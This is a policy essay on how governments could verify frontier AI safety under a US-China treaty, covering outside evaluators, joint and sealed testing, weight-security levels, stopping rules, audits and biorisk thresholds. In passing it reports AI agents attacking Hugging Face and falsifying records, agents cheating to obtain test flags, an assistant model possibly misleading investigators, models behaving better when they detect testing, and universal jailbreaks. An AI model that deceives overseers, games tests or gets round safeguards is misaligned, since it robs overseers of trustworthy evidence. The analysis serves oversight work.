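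In September, Amodei (2026) suggested in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that each frontier company give a permanent team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, which companies could do at once. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they could do this "at the level of nuts and bolts". Altman said OpenAI would adopt the idea too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

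Anthropic began giving outside evaluators employee-level access in October, starting with six people from METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute publicly without revealing the redacted content. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological part of Anthropic's August risk report, has less access and needs approval to publish.

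Evaluators working on site could settle some of Beijing's doubts about Heron. They could see which model the researchers use and watch it do ordinary work, when there are fewer signs that it is being tested. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But bank supervisors have legal authority, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially, but they still depend on it for access. METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews that Anthropic supplied, and METR wrote that year that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game them.

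The Hugging Face investigation had similar limits. In July, METR had set out what a full inquiry should establish, including whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work. It expected such an inquiry to take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues six days on its premises, chose the dates they could examine, and excluded earlier training incidents and its own fixes, but it gave them more transcripts when they pointed out gaps. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they were aware while drafting and editing that companies might not invite investigators in again, but they stand by their conclusions.

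The researchers also could not read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied for most of the analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They caught Sol making errors and describing agents' conduct too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. A treaty inspectorate would face the same volume of material and would probably also need AI to read it, and each government would want to know whose AI the inspectors were using.

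Embedded evaluators don't guarantee agreement either. METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report, with access to a private version and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two organisations were on good terms and had much the same evidence, while Washington and Beijing would start with far less goodwill and far less shared evidence.

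An international body would answer the objection that the tester belongs to the other side. But it would need American and Chinese companies to let foreigners handle their best models, and it would have to recruit from a small pool of experts, many of whom work for those companies. Beijing would not accept METR as the tester, because it is an American organisation and Chinese state media have already dismissed Amodei's plan as a ploy. Each country might accept a domestic team testing inside its own laboratories while a few technicians from a third country, such as Singapore, observe. Even that would go well beyond what either government has offered.

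### What joint testing has shown so far

Only friendly governments have tried testing models together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Singapore. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. China has never been a member.

In the network's first exercise, in late 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for academic knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. They found that the results could be affected by small differences in method and in how a host had optimised the model. The second exercise covered ten languages and found that people often needed to check automated graders, because a grader that works in English may misjudge an answer in Telugu or Swahili. The third,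 in July 2025, tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber abilities. The network did not list the United States among the participants.

This testing was easier than the testing a treaty would need. The institutes mostly used models that anyone could download, no company stood to lose a product launch, and no team had a motive to cheat. Their results still differed, and those differences are a fair estimate of the minimum that Washington and Beijing should expect. A mismatch between an American and a Chinese score would therefore be poor evidence of bad faith.

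Chinese developers have published few test results to compare. Concordia AI found none alongside recent releases from five of ten leading developers. Those five may still test their models and keep the results private, but an American official would often have no published results from which to judge whether a Chinese laboratory's methods resembled AISI's.

### Testing without giving away secrets

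Some results are dangerous to share. A list of the biology questions that Heron answers well would show an attacker what to ask. A cyber test may uncover flaws that nobody has fixed, as happened in July, when OpenAI's agents found unknown ones in the software store. If American testers told Beijing about such a flaw immediately, Beijing could exploit it, but if they said nothing, they would be withholding part of the result. Under a protocol, testers could report the flaw to the software's maker first and to the other government after the repair, though intelligence services on both sides would be tempted to make exceptions.

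Companies also have secrets to protect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that scores for Anthropic's models were rising about 1.9 times as fast as before, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing what drives the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. This argument is reasonable, and Beijing could use it to refuse an American inspector.

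Anyone trusted with such material also becomes a target for thieves. METR has disclosed two security incidents this year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, someone probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

In a *sealed test*, the American side would load Heron's weights onto a machine that both governments had examined, and the Chinese side would load its exercises. Only an agreed result would come out, such as the number of networks Heron took over, so neither side would see the other's secrets. The method works well for multiple-choice questions but poorly for agents, because a score alone doesn't show how a model earned it. For example, ExploitGym's scorer would have accepted flags that agents had got by cheating, and it took more than a thousand transcripts to establish what they had done. The machine would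 also have to let testers improve prompts and retrain the model, or a low score would mean little. Each government would also have to believe that the other had hidden nothing in the hardware.

In *parallel testing*, each country tests its own models and reports the results. This reveals almost no sensitive information and could start immediately, but the other side can't check the results. Unverified results may be enough for sharing early warnings, but not for deciding whether a rival has broken a treaty.

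*Shared methods with private data* fall in between. The two sides would agree on how to write an exercise, which harness to use and how to score, and each would keep its own exercises secret. They could then compare the two sets on open-weight models, which hold no secrets. Invented figures for sets of 100 exercises might look like this:

| Model | Solved in the American set | Solved in the Chinese set |
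|---|---|---|
| First open-weight model | 22 | 15 |
| Second open-weight model | 38 | 31 |
| Third open-weight model | 55 | 49 |

The Chinese exercises are harder by six or seven points, so if Heron solves 47 of the American ones, it should solve about 40 of the Chinese ones. With so few exercises, its Chinese score could fall anywhere from the high twenties to the low fifties by chance. But a score of 15 would mean that something had gone wrong, such as a leak, a different model or a model trained to fail.

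The comparison is modeled on the joint nuclear test experiments of 1988. It could begin without a treaty, and it would fit within the exchange of testing practices that Bessent has described. But to score Heron itself on the Chinese exercises, without its safeguards, Chinese technicians would have to bring those exercises into an American facility. They would have to assume that their hosts had copied every exercise, and write a new set before the next visit.

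## What would a common safety standard require of developers?

If American and Chinese testers agreed that Heron had crossed the cyber threshold, the treaty would still have to specify what Heron's developer must do next. Most existing rules require a developer to write and follow its own safety plan. An inspector can easily check whether it has done so, but a developer with a poor plan can still comply fully.

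### One requirement, written three ways

A *process standard* requires developers to carry out a task, such as assessing a risk. A *performance standard* requires safeguards that withstand a stated attack, and an *outcome standard* requires harm to stay below a limit. The protection of model weights shows the difference well because RAND, an American research institute, has ranked the possible thieves by strength. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) defines five security levels. A company reaches a level if it can probably stop attacks at that level and below.

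| Level | Attacker | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gang or insider | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency, routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Most capable states, top priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

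A process standard might read: "The developer shall decide which security level Heron's weights need, write down the measures meant to achieve it, follow them and review them every year." An auditor could read the plan, check the date of the last review, and see whether only the people named in the plan can open the files, but would have to pass a company that chose SL1 and put a password on the weights.

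The performance version is "Heron's weights shall withstand an SL3 attack." To check it, an auditor could hire ten professionals, give them $1 million, several months and one employee's login, and see whether they get the weights. If they do, Heron's makers have failed the standard, but a failed attack is weaker evidence that they have met it. Showing with 95% confidence that such an attack works less than one time in 20 would take 59 failed attacks in a row, since 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. Those attacks would cost $59 million. Nobody could mount a realistic SL5 attack for an audit.

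At the higher levels, auditors would have to examine the design and test parts of it. Suppose Heron's weights fill 2 terabytes and the servers that hold them can send out no more than 10 gigabytes a day. A thief would need 200 days to copy the weights over the network, which gives the company time to notice. An auditor can test the daily limit in an afternoon. Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing data in 2025.

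An outcome standard could read, "The chance that anyone steals Heron's weights shall stay below 1% a year." This leaves the company free to choose its methods and comes closest to what other governments care about, but an auditor could hardly ever confirm that the company meets it. By the same arithmetic as for failed test runs, confirmation would take 299 years without a theft, or 30 years without one across ten similar companies. Even then, thefts may have gone unnoticed. Outcome standards are more useful after an incident, when a court has to decide who pays.

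A treaty would probably work best with a performance standard at SL3 and a list of required measures above it. Above SL3 there is also a political difficulty, because the attackers at SL4 and SL5 include the intelligence services of the countries that would sign. An American company would be defending Heron against China, and a Chinese inspector who checked the defences would learn how to get past them. In November the United States and nine partners, none of them China, promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technologies, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). China's foreign ministry responded by criticising exclusive groupings. Each country would probably insist on checking its own companies' security and telling the other only which level they had reached.

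### What developers must do now

The newest set of promises is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed on 29 September. Some coverage calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, but Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* shows that this is the title of the same document. The table compares it with the European code, the three state laws and China's rules, including the 2025 version of China's governance framework.

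| | EU Code of Practice | California, New York and Illinois | China's governance framework | China's service rules | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding | Binding; New York from 2027, Illinois in stages from 2027 | Voluntary | Binding | Voluntary |
| Who checks | EU AI Office | State attorneys general; in Illinois also an auditor | Nobody in particular | Cyberspace regulators | An auditor the company hires, and its board |
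| Written risk plan | Yes | Yes | Advised | Security assessment, mostly of content | Internal controls |
| Outside check | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Annual audit in Illinois only | Not required | Not required | Yes |
| Approval before release | No, but the AI Office gets a report | No | No | In effect, for many public chatbots | No |
| Stopping rule | Company must not proceed if it finds the risk unacceptable | Only what the company writes for itself | Advice on emergency shut-off | For illegal content | None |
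| Weight security | Against outsiders and insiders | Company must describe its practices | General advice | General security law | Not mentioned |
| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days, by severity | 15 days in California, 72 hours in the others | None | None specific to frontier models | None |
| Political content | No | No | Treated as a risk | Controlled | No |
| Open release | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Not covered | Not mentioned |

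All of these except China's service rules call for developers to look for severe risks and keep some controls against them. This shared minimum is a process standard. Reporting incidents to a government is nearly part of it, but the accord omits such reports.

California's *SB 53* (2025) shows how such a standard works. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of unreleased weights. The law sets no level for any of them, but it makes the company's own promises legally binding, with a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Each fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law counts as large. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

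Only the state's attorney general can seek that fine. New York and Illinois also leave enforcement to the state and expressly bar private lawsuits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. In Illinois, later violations can cost $3 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

California and the European code define reportable incidents differently, which the table's row on incidents does not show. California gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, but the theft of a model's weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The European code gives a company five days to report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights.

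The attack on Hugging Face in July hurt nobody physically, so a developer in OpenAI's position would have had to report it to California only if the agents' falsified records counted as deceiving the developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Whether the records met that test is arguable.

### Where the rules conflict

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits, which DLA Piper (2026) describes as the main difference between three otherwise very similar laws. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The law prohibits certain financial ties between the two, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from transparency to verification. That is fair,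 but the verification is limited. The auditor checks compliance with the law, whose central duty is to follow a framework that the company wrote, so Heron's makers could get a clean audit for an SL1 plan.

The accord has the same weakness to a greater degree. According to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), auditors assess whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, broadly welcomes the accord but notes that each laboratory picks its own auditor.

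CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies later agreed, on 3 December, to hire an auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January. The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards they will audit against. This may be harmless, since an auditor can use January to get to know the company, but it suggests that the signatories found it easier to agree on having audits than on what a model or its safeguards should have to pass.

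Washington and Beijing start from opposite positions on approval before release. Many Chinese chatbots in effect need a regulator's acceptance before the public can use them, while Trump's June order rules out a licence. The gap is narrower than it looks, because Chinese regulators mostly examine content, and their acceptance of a chatbot gives Washington little information about whether it can break into a network. A treaty could borrow the European arrangement, under which the developer submits a report on the model but doesn't wait for permission. Adding a fixed delay of, say, 30 days would give the other side time to object.

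Open release is a harder conflict, because nobody can protect weights at SL3 and also publish them. California avoids the issue by covering only "unreleased" weights. The European code drops its security duties for a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download. This exemption is reasonable for a single company, since a thief would gain little by stealing such a model, but it lets one reckless release lower the requirement for every other company. A treaty could require a developer to show, before publishing the weights, that the model stays below the thresholds even with its safeguards removed. That requirement would burden Chinese companies most, because they publish many of the best open-weight models.

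Control of political content is the easiest conflict to deal with, because a treaty about catastrophic harm can leave it out. Each country would keep its own speech laws. Negotiators would need to specify in the treaty that whether a model will discuss Tiananmen does not affect compliance.

### A promise to stop, unless others don't

A stopping rule requires a developer to halt training or release when a model is too dangerous for its safeguards. In the state laws and the European code, the developer itself writes the rule or decides when it applies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that OpenAI make its thresholds measurable and enforceable from outside, and remove its leaders' power to overrule the company's safety advisers.

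Anthropic's experience shows why a company might hesitate to bind itself. Its Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

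The arguments for and against the change both seem partly right. The argument for it is that if one careful company stops while its rivals carry on, a less careful company will build the dangerous model anyway, so a pause by a single company might delay it very little. The argument against it is that a pledge to stop matters most when stopping is expensive, which is when the new policy releases Anthropic from it. A government can't rely on a promise that lapses under competition.

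The condition has odd results if every company follows it as a rule. Suppose a company must stop only if its model is too dangerous *and* it leads by more than three months. Heron's makers lead by five months, so they stop. Their rival keeps working, and after two months the lead is down to three. Heron's makers no longer have to stop, even though Heron's safeguards have not improved. If the two companies had started level, neither would have had to stop, and both could have developed models that were too dangerous without breaking the rule, even if each would gladly have stopped if the other did.

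A treaty could supply the missing condition. Its stopping rule might read:

"A developer whose model has crossed a threshold in the annex shall suspend further training and internal use until its safeguards meet the standard for that threshold. This duty applies to every covered developer, whatever its position relative to other developers."

A common standard wouldn't require anyone to measure a developer's lead, which would be difficult because companies don't know what their rivals have trained but not released. That problem would return if a strong developer worked in a country that hadn't signed. The parties would then have to choose between following the rule regardless of what outsiders did and allowing an exception in response to outsiders, which could apply so often that the rule had little effect.

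Negotiators should also decide how a developer may change its own rules. In California, a company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Read literally, the law would let a company delete its stopping rule, resume training the next day and publish the change weeks later. A treaty could require notice before the change, which would be a small burden on an honest company.

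### Why nobody has written the standard yet

Governments usually leave the technical details of safety to standards bodies, whose committees of experts from industry and elsewhere publish requirements for products such as plugs and pressure vessels. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) typically takes about three years to produce a standard. By comparison, models went from failing all of the UK institute's expert-level hacking exercises to solving most of them in about one year. The European committees drafting standards for other parts of the AI Act received their request in 2023 and missed a 2025 deadline.

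ISO published a standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023. It covers an organisation's processes, so a company could be certified whether its most capable model sorts invoices or finds zero-day vulnerabilities.

Besides the problem of speed, a committee needs safeguards that are known to work. The UK institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes attempts to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets round a model's refusals across many harmful requests. The institute's experts found one for every system they tested. For biological misuse, it took them about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. This suggests that a performance standard could specify how many hours of expert effort a safeguard must withstand. But one team compared only two models, and once someone posts a jailbreak online, others may be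 able to copy it in seconds, however long it took to find. If a standard had required 100 hours, probably no product could have met it.

There is even less agreement on how to measure alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend. The accord requires companies to monitor it, but there is no accepted unit for reporting the results. Developers can count bad behaviour in tests, but a low count is hard to trust because models may behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. A committee could now write a standard for the monitoring itself. Testers would plant 100 harmful actions among an agent's ordinary work and count how many the company's monitors catch. Inspectors in either country could interpret a score of 95, although planted actions may be easier to spot than real ones.

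These gaps affect every rule that relies on audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law and found that the duties it lists form a sequence, in which severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits depend on earlier steps that the blueprint doesn't state. California has begun one such step with laws, signed in October, that create a process for validating AI auditors.

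Companies could write standards faster than a committee, and the accord's signatories have promised to meet regularly to do so. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. If a government wants companies to agree on a common stopping point, it may first have to legalize those discussions.

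### One standard, or several that count as equal

The parties could adopt one identical standard, or each could keep its own and accept the other's as sufficient, which is called *mutual recognition*. SB 53 contains a small, one-sided version of mutual recognition for incident reports. California may designate a federal rule that is "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" its own. A developer that chooses to follow the federal rule then counts as complying with California's, but violates state law if it breaks the federal rule. If the federal rule stops being equivalent, California must withdraw the designation. The official summary of the Illinois law, on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), mentions a similar provision for "interoperability" with other regimes.

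A treaty could copy this clause almost word for word, which would suit two governments that do not want to rewrite their laws for each other. But the clause depends on judging two rules to be equivalent and trusting the people who apply them. In 1998, the EU and the United States signed an agreement that was meant to let each rely on the other's inspections of medicine factories. Although the two were allies and both knew how to inspect these factories, the American regulator did not recognise the inspectors of every EU country until 2019.

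Mutual recognition also has a weakness that matters for some duties much more than for others. Suppose ten companies hold models as dangerous as Heron. If each has a 1% chance of losing its weights in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%.

If one country's weaker standard leaves a single company with a 20% chance, the figure becomes

1 − 0.99^9 × 0.8 ≈ 27%.

Every developer must meet the same minimum standard for securing model weights, because one careless company nearly triples the danger for everybody. Both sides also need the same definition of an incident, because an alert channel fails if one side doesn't think it has anything to report. Many other requirements could differ between countries. It hardly matters to Beijing whether an American company answers for its safety plan to a board committee or a state official, as long as somebody with authority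 reads it and can act.

Each government would have to decide duty by duty whether to recognize the other's assessments. A Chinese security assessment might not count at all on cyber capabilities today, but it might count for a good deal in two years if Chinese regulators add tests for them. Sharing test methods, as Bessent proposed in November, would help because neither government can call the other's tests equivalent before it has seen them.

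### Do standards protect the companies that write them?

The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulating frontier AI within five weeks of one another this year. Their competitors have reason to be suspicious. The newsletter AI Central argues that the White House accord describes safety teams, outside evaluators and board committees that the signatories already have. If Congress turned the accord into law, smaller companies and open-weight developers would have to build these from nothing. The newsletter also reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has described the laboratories' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors.

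Secrecy puts smaller developers at a further disadvantage. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported resentment among smaller labs after the biggest companies met officials at the White House in August to discuss a framework that the public cannot read. A company can't prepare for a rule it hasn't seen, so the companies at the meeting have a head start.

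The state laws put most of their duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so start-ups have little to fear, but the burden would still fall mostly on companies that are nearly big enough to compete. If audits and security cost $20 million a year (an invented figure), they would take 4% of the revenue of a company that has just crossed the threshold and 0.04% of the revenue of one with $50 billion.

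A better reply is that a stolen model does as much damage whether its developer is large or small. California's legislators exempted smaller companies from SB 53 for now, but noted that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. If a ten-person laboratory trained a model as capable as Heron, exempting the laboratory would protect competition but endanger everyone whose network the model could break into.

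Drafters can also reduce the advantage that a standard gives large companies. A process standard modelled on Google's organisation chart requires a small company to fill every role on the chart. Under a performance standard, the same company could rent computing from a provider that already meets SL3 and have its models tested at a public institute. Published rules and public money for audits would help too. Some advantage would remain, because defending weights against a criminal gang is expensive for anyone. If Chinese developers suspected that an American standard described what OpenAI and Anthropic already do, Beijing would raise the same objection as the smaller American laboratories, and it would have more power to refuse the standard.

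## How would test results become a judgement of acceptable risk?

Even if Heron's makers met every safety standard in the treaty, somebody would have to decide whether the remaining danger was small enough. No test can settle that, because the risk also depends heavily on things a test doesn't measure. If a trial found that Heron raised novices' success from 10% to 25%, the result would be the same whether ten people in the world wanted to start an epidemic or ten thousand did, and whether or not the companies that sell synthetic DNA checked what their customers ordered.

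### From a trial to expected deaths

To turn a trial result into a number of deaths, an assessor has to multiply several quantities:

added deaths per year = n × (p₁ − p₀) × (1 − s) × d

Here n is the number of attempts a year, p₀ and p₁ are the chances that an attempt succeeds without and with the model, s is the share of attackers whom the safeguards keep from getting the model's help, and d is the average number of deaths in a successful attack. With the earlier figures for Heron, s = 90%, and d = 100,000, the result is an average of 150 deaths a year. In most years nobody would die, but about once every 670 years an attack would kill 100,000 people.

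Trials with novices provide evidence about p₀ and p₁, although they measure success in a supervised laboratory. Experts' attempts to bypass a model's refusals provide evidence about s. There is much less evidence about n and d, because bioterrorism has been very rare and no known attack has started an epidemic.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated a number for every link in one scenario, a lone attacker who engineers a virus. He drew on past cases, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews. He imagined AI that enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. About 981,000 people could then engineer such a virus, up from 89,000. The annual probability of an epidemic would rise less steeply, from 0.15% to about 1%, partly because Righetti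 thinks these graduates are much less likely to try than biologists with doctorates. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000.

The estimate of how many people would try is probably the least reliable. For graduates without AI, Righetti assumes 0.03 attempts a year per million capable people, or one attempt in about 170 years if 200,000 graduates are capable. No historical record is long enough to check such a rate, and a single new case could change it severalfold. Righetti also assumes that AI would double the rate among graduates, whereas the Heron calculation kept the number of attempts fixed. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) reviewed his model and arrived at 8,000 deaths a year in the AI scenario, with a range nearly as wide as his.

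### How far apart the forecasters are

In a larger 2025 survey, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The table gives their median answers, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The last column shows the minimum expected deaths, which is each probability multiplied by 100,000.

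| Scenario | Annual probability | Expected deaths a year, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 300 |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% | 1,250 |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% | 400 |

With Righetti's central figure of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the first two rows would become 7,500 and 37,500.

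The 0.4% is reassuring, but it should be compared with the 1.25%, not the 1.5%. It also depends on demanding safeguards, which in the institute's fuller description include keeping the weights of frontier models closed, so it is a poor guide to the risk if companies keep publishing them. Screening DNA orders would also stop some attackers who never use AI, so the drop can't all be credited to AI safeguards.

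Most of those surveyed did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. If the experts' answers were reliable, the risk should then have been about 1.5%. After that result, however, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters for the same institute (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*), and the median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%. The two surveys asked different people, and the question had changed slightly to include outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. Even so, if a treaty had used the first survey to make this test its trigger, its members would have concluded that the risk had risen fivefold, which the second panel's estimate did not support.

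A quarter of the 77 forecasters put the probability at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. To see how much this difference matters, suppose they all think a new model would multiply the risk by five, and the treaty allows 0.1 percentage points of added risk a year, as in the Heron example.

| Forecaster | Baseline | Added by the model | Added if safeguards stop 95% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
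| 25th percentile | 0.005% | 0.02 points | 0.001 points |
| Median | 0.3% | 1.2 points | 0.06 points |
| 75th percentile | 1% | 4 points | 0.2 points |

The three forecasters agree about what the model can do, but the first would release it without safeguards, the second would release it with them, and the third would not release it either way.

The choice of panel can therefore determine whether a risk is judged acceptable. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports an earlier exercise in which the median biorisk expert estimated a 10.25% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100. About nine in ten superforecasters gave lower estimates. Specialists' greater knowledge of biology doesn't make them better forecasters. Before the results of Hong's laboratory trial came out, the median virologist predicted that 40% of novices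 with AI would finish the core tasks, and the median superforecaster predicted 16%. The true figure was 5%.

The same survey suggests that the Heron calculation overstated the link between trial results and attacks. The calculation assumed that if novices succeed 2.5 times as often with AI in the laboratory, attackers do too. When Parry and colleagues asked about a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate of risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold difference in success little more than doubled the estimated risk. Part of the reason may be that the question also counted laboratory accidents, whose risk would hardly change if novices had help.

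Shared evidence did bring the forecasters' estimates closer together. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the trial's results and each other's forecasts, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2% and the spread narrowed noticeably. American and Chinese experts might well converge too if they looked at the same trial, though forecasters in a survey have no national interest in the answer.

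### Where the limit could come from

Other industries have numerical limits on risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. American aviation rules limit failures that would prevent a safe landing to one in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

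Neither limit fits AI without changes. An engineer can reach one in a billion by combining three independent systems that each fail once in 1,000 hours, but safeguards on a model are seldom independent, since a trick that gets past one monitor may get past another. The nuclear limit was designed for people living near a power station, and it would permit a small risk to everyone. If an epidemic risk amounts to 1,500 expected deaths a year among eight billion people, each person's risk is about 1 in 5 million, well inside the "broadly acceptable" zone.

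Regulators often set lower permitted frequencies for larger disasters. Suppose a government tolerates an accident with 1,000 deaths once every 1,000 years. To keep expected deaths per year the same, it would tolerate an epidemic with 100,000 deaths once every 100,000 years. Heron with its better safeguards adds one attack about every 1,300 years, so it meets the treaty's limit but exceeds this stricter one by a factor of 75.

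A second approach compares the model with dangers that already exist. A rule might forbid any model from raising the annual risk by more than a tenth. The advantage is that the three forecasters in the table would reach the same decision, even if they disagreed about how many terrorists there are. If a model would increase the risk fivefold and safeguards stopped 95% of the increase, the risk would still rise by 20% whatever the baseline, so all three would refuse the model. If the safeguards stopped 98%, all three would accept it. They could still disagree about whether the model multiplies the risk by five. The rule is also as strict about a tiny danger as about a large one, and the baseline would have to stay at a fixed date, or each new model could add another tenth.

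Cost-benefit analysis would count a model's benefits as well as its harms. Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths a year in his scenario at about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million each. A model worth $200 billion a year to its users would pass. But at the top of his range, which is more than 20 times his central estimate, the same model would fail badly. Governments also put different values on a life, usually lower in poorer countries, and few negotiators would want to write such a value into a treaty.

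The last option is to use a capability threshold as a proxy for the limit on risk, roughly as Koessler and colleagues recommend. They would have companies decide how much risk is acceptable, model how harm could occur to find the capability level at which risk exceeds that limit, and then base most decisions on capability, because it is easier to measure than risk. Until risk estimates improve, they think a risk threshold should inform these decisions but not determine them.

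They argue for stating a risk threshold because it measures what society cares about and can use one unit for cyberattacks and pathogens, so that companies don't spend heavily on a small danger and neglect a larger one. A threshold also makes it harder for a company to decide what is acceptable after seeing the result. They concede that it gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate instead. Rival governments would be even more tempted to do this, and nobody could easily prove that an estimate of 0.03 attempts per million people was dishonest.

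Working backwards also shows when a threshold doesn't match the risk limit it is meant to enforce. Heron's treaty allowed 0.001 additional attacks a year and required safeguards once a model doubled novices' success. With 1,000 attempts a year and a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, a model just short of doubling that chance would need no safeguards but would add almost 0.01 attacks a year, nearly ten times the limit. Staying within the limit would require a threshold of a 10% increase, from 10 successes per 100 novices to 11. By the usual formula, detecting that reliably takes about 15,000 people in each group, and Hong's trial had 153 altogether. The negotiators would have to accept more risk or require safeguards long before anyone could demonstrate uplift.

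Righetti acknowledges a long dispute over whether numerical risk assessment suits terrorism, and cites two scholars who used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached vastly different conclusions. Such estimates seem too weak to be the sole basis for deciding whether a company may release a model. They are more useful for showing where people disagree, since a dispute about the number of attackers requires different evidence from one about how well the safeguards work.

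### A small safety case

A safety case lets a company combine numbers with other kinds of evidence. It needs to state a claim precise enough for somebody to attack. Anthropic has published sketches of such cases and says the conclusion should ideally be "a bound on the probability of catastrophe", while a full case could run to hundreds of pages. A very short one for Heron, with invented evidence, might go like this:

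- Claim: selling access to Heron will add fewer than 0.001 successful biological attacks a year.
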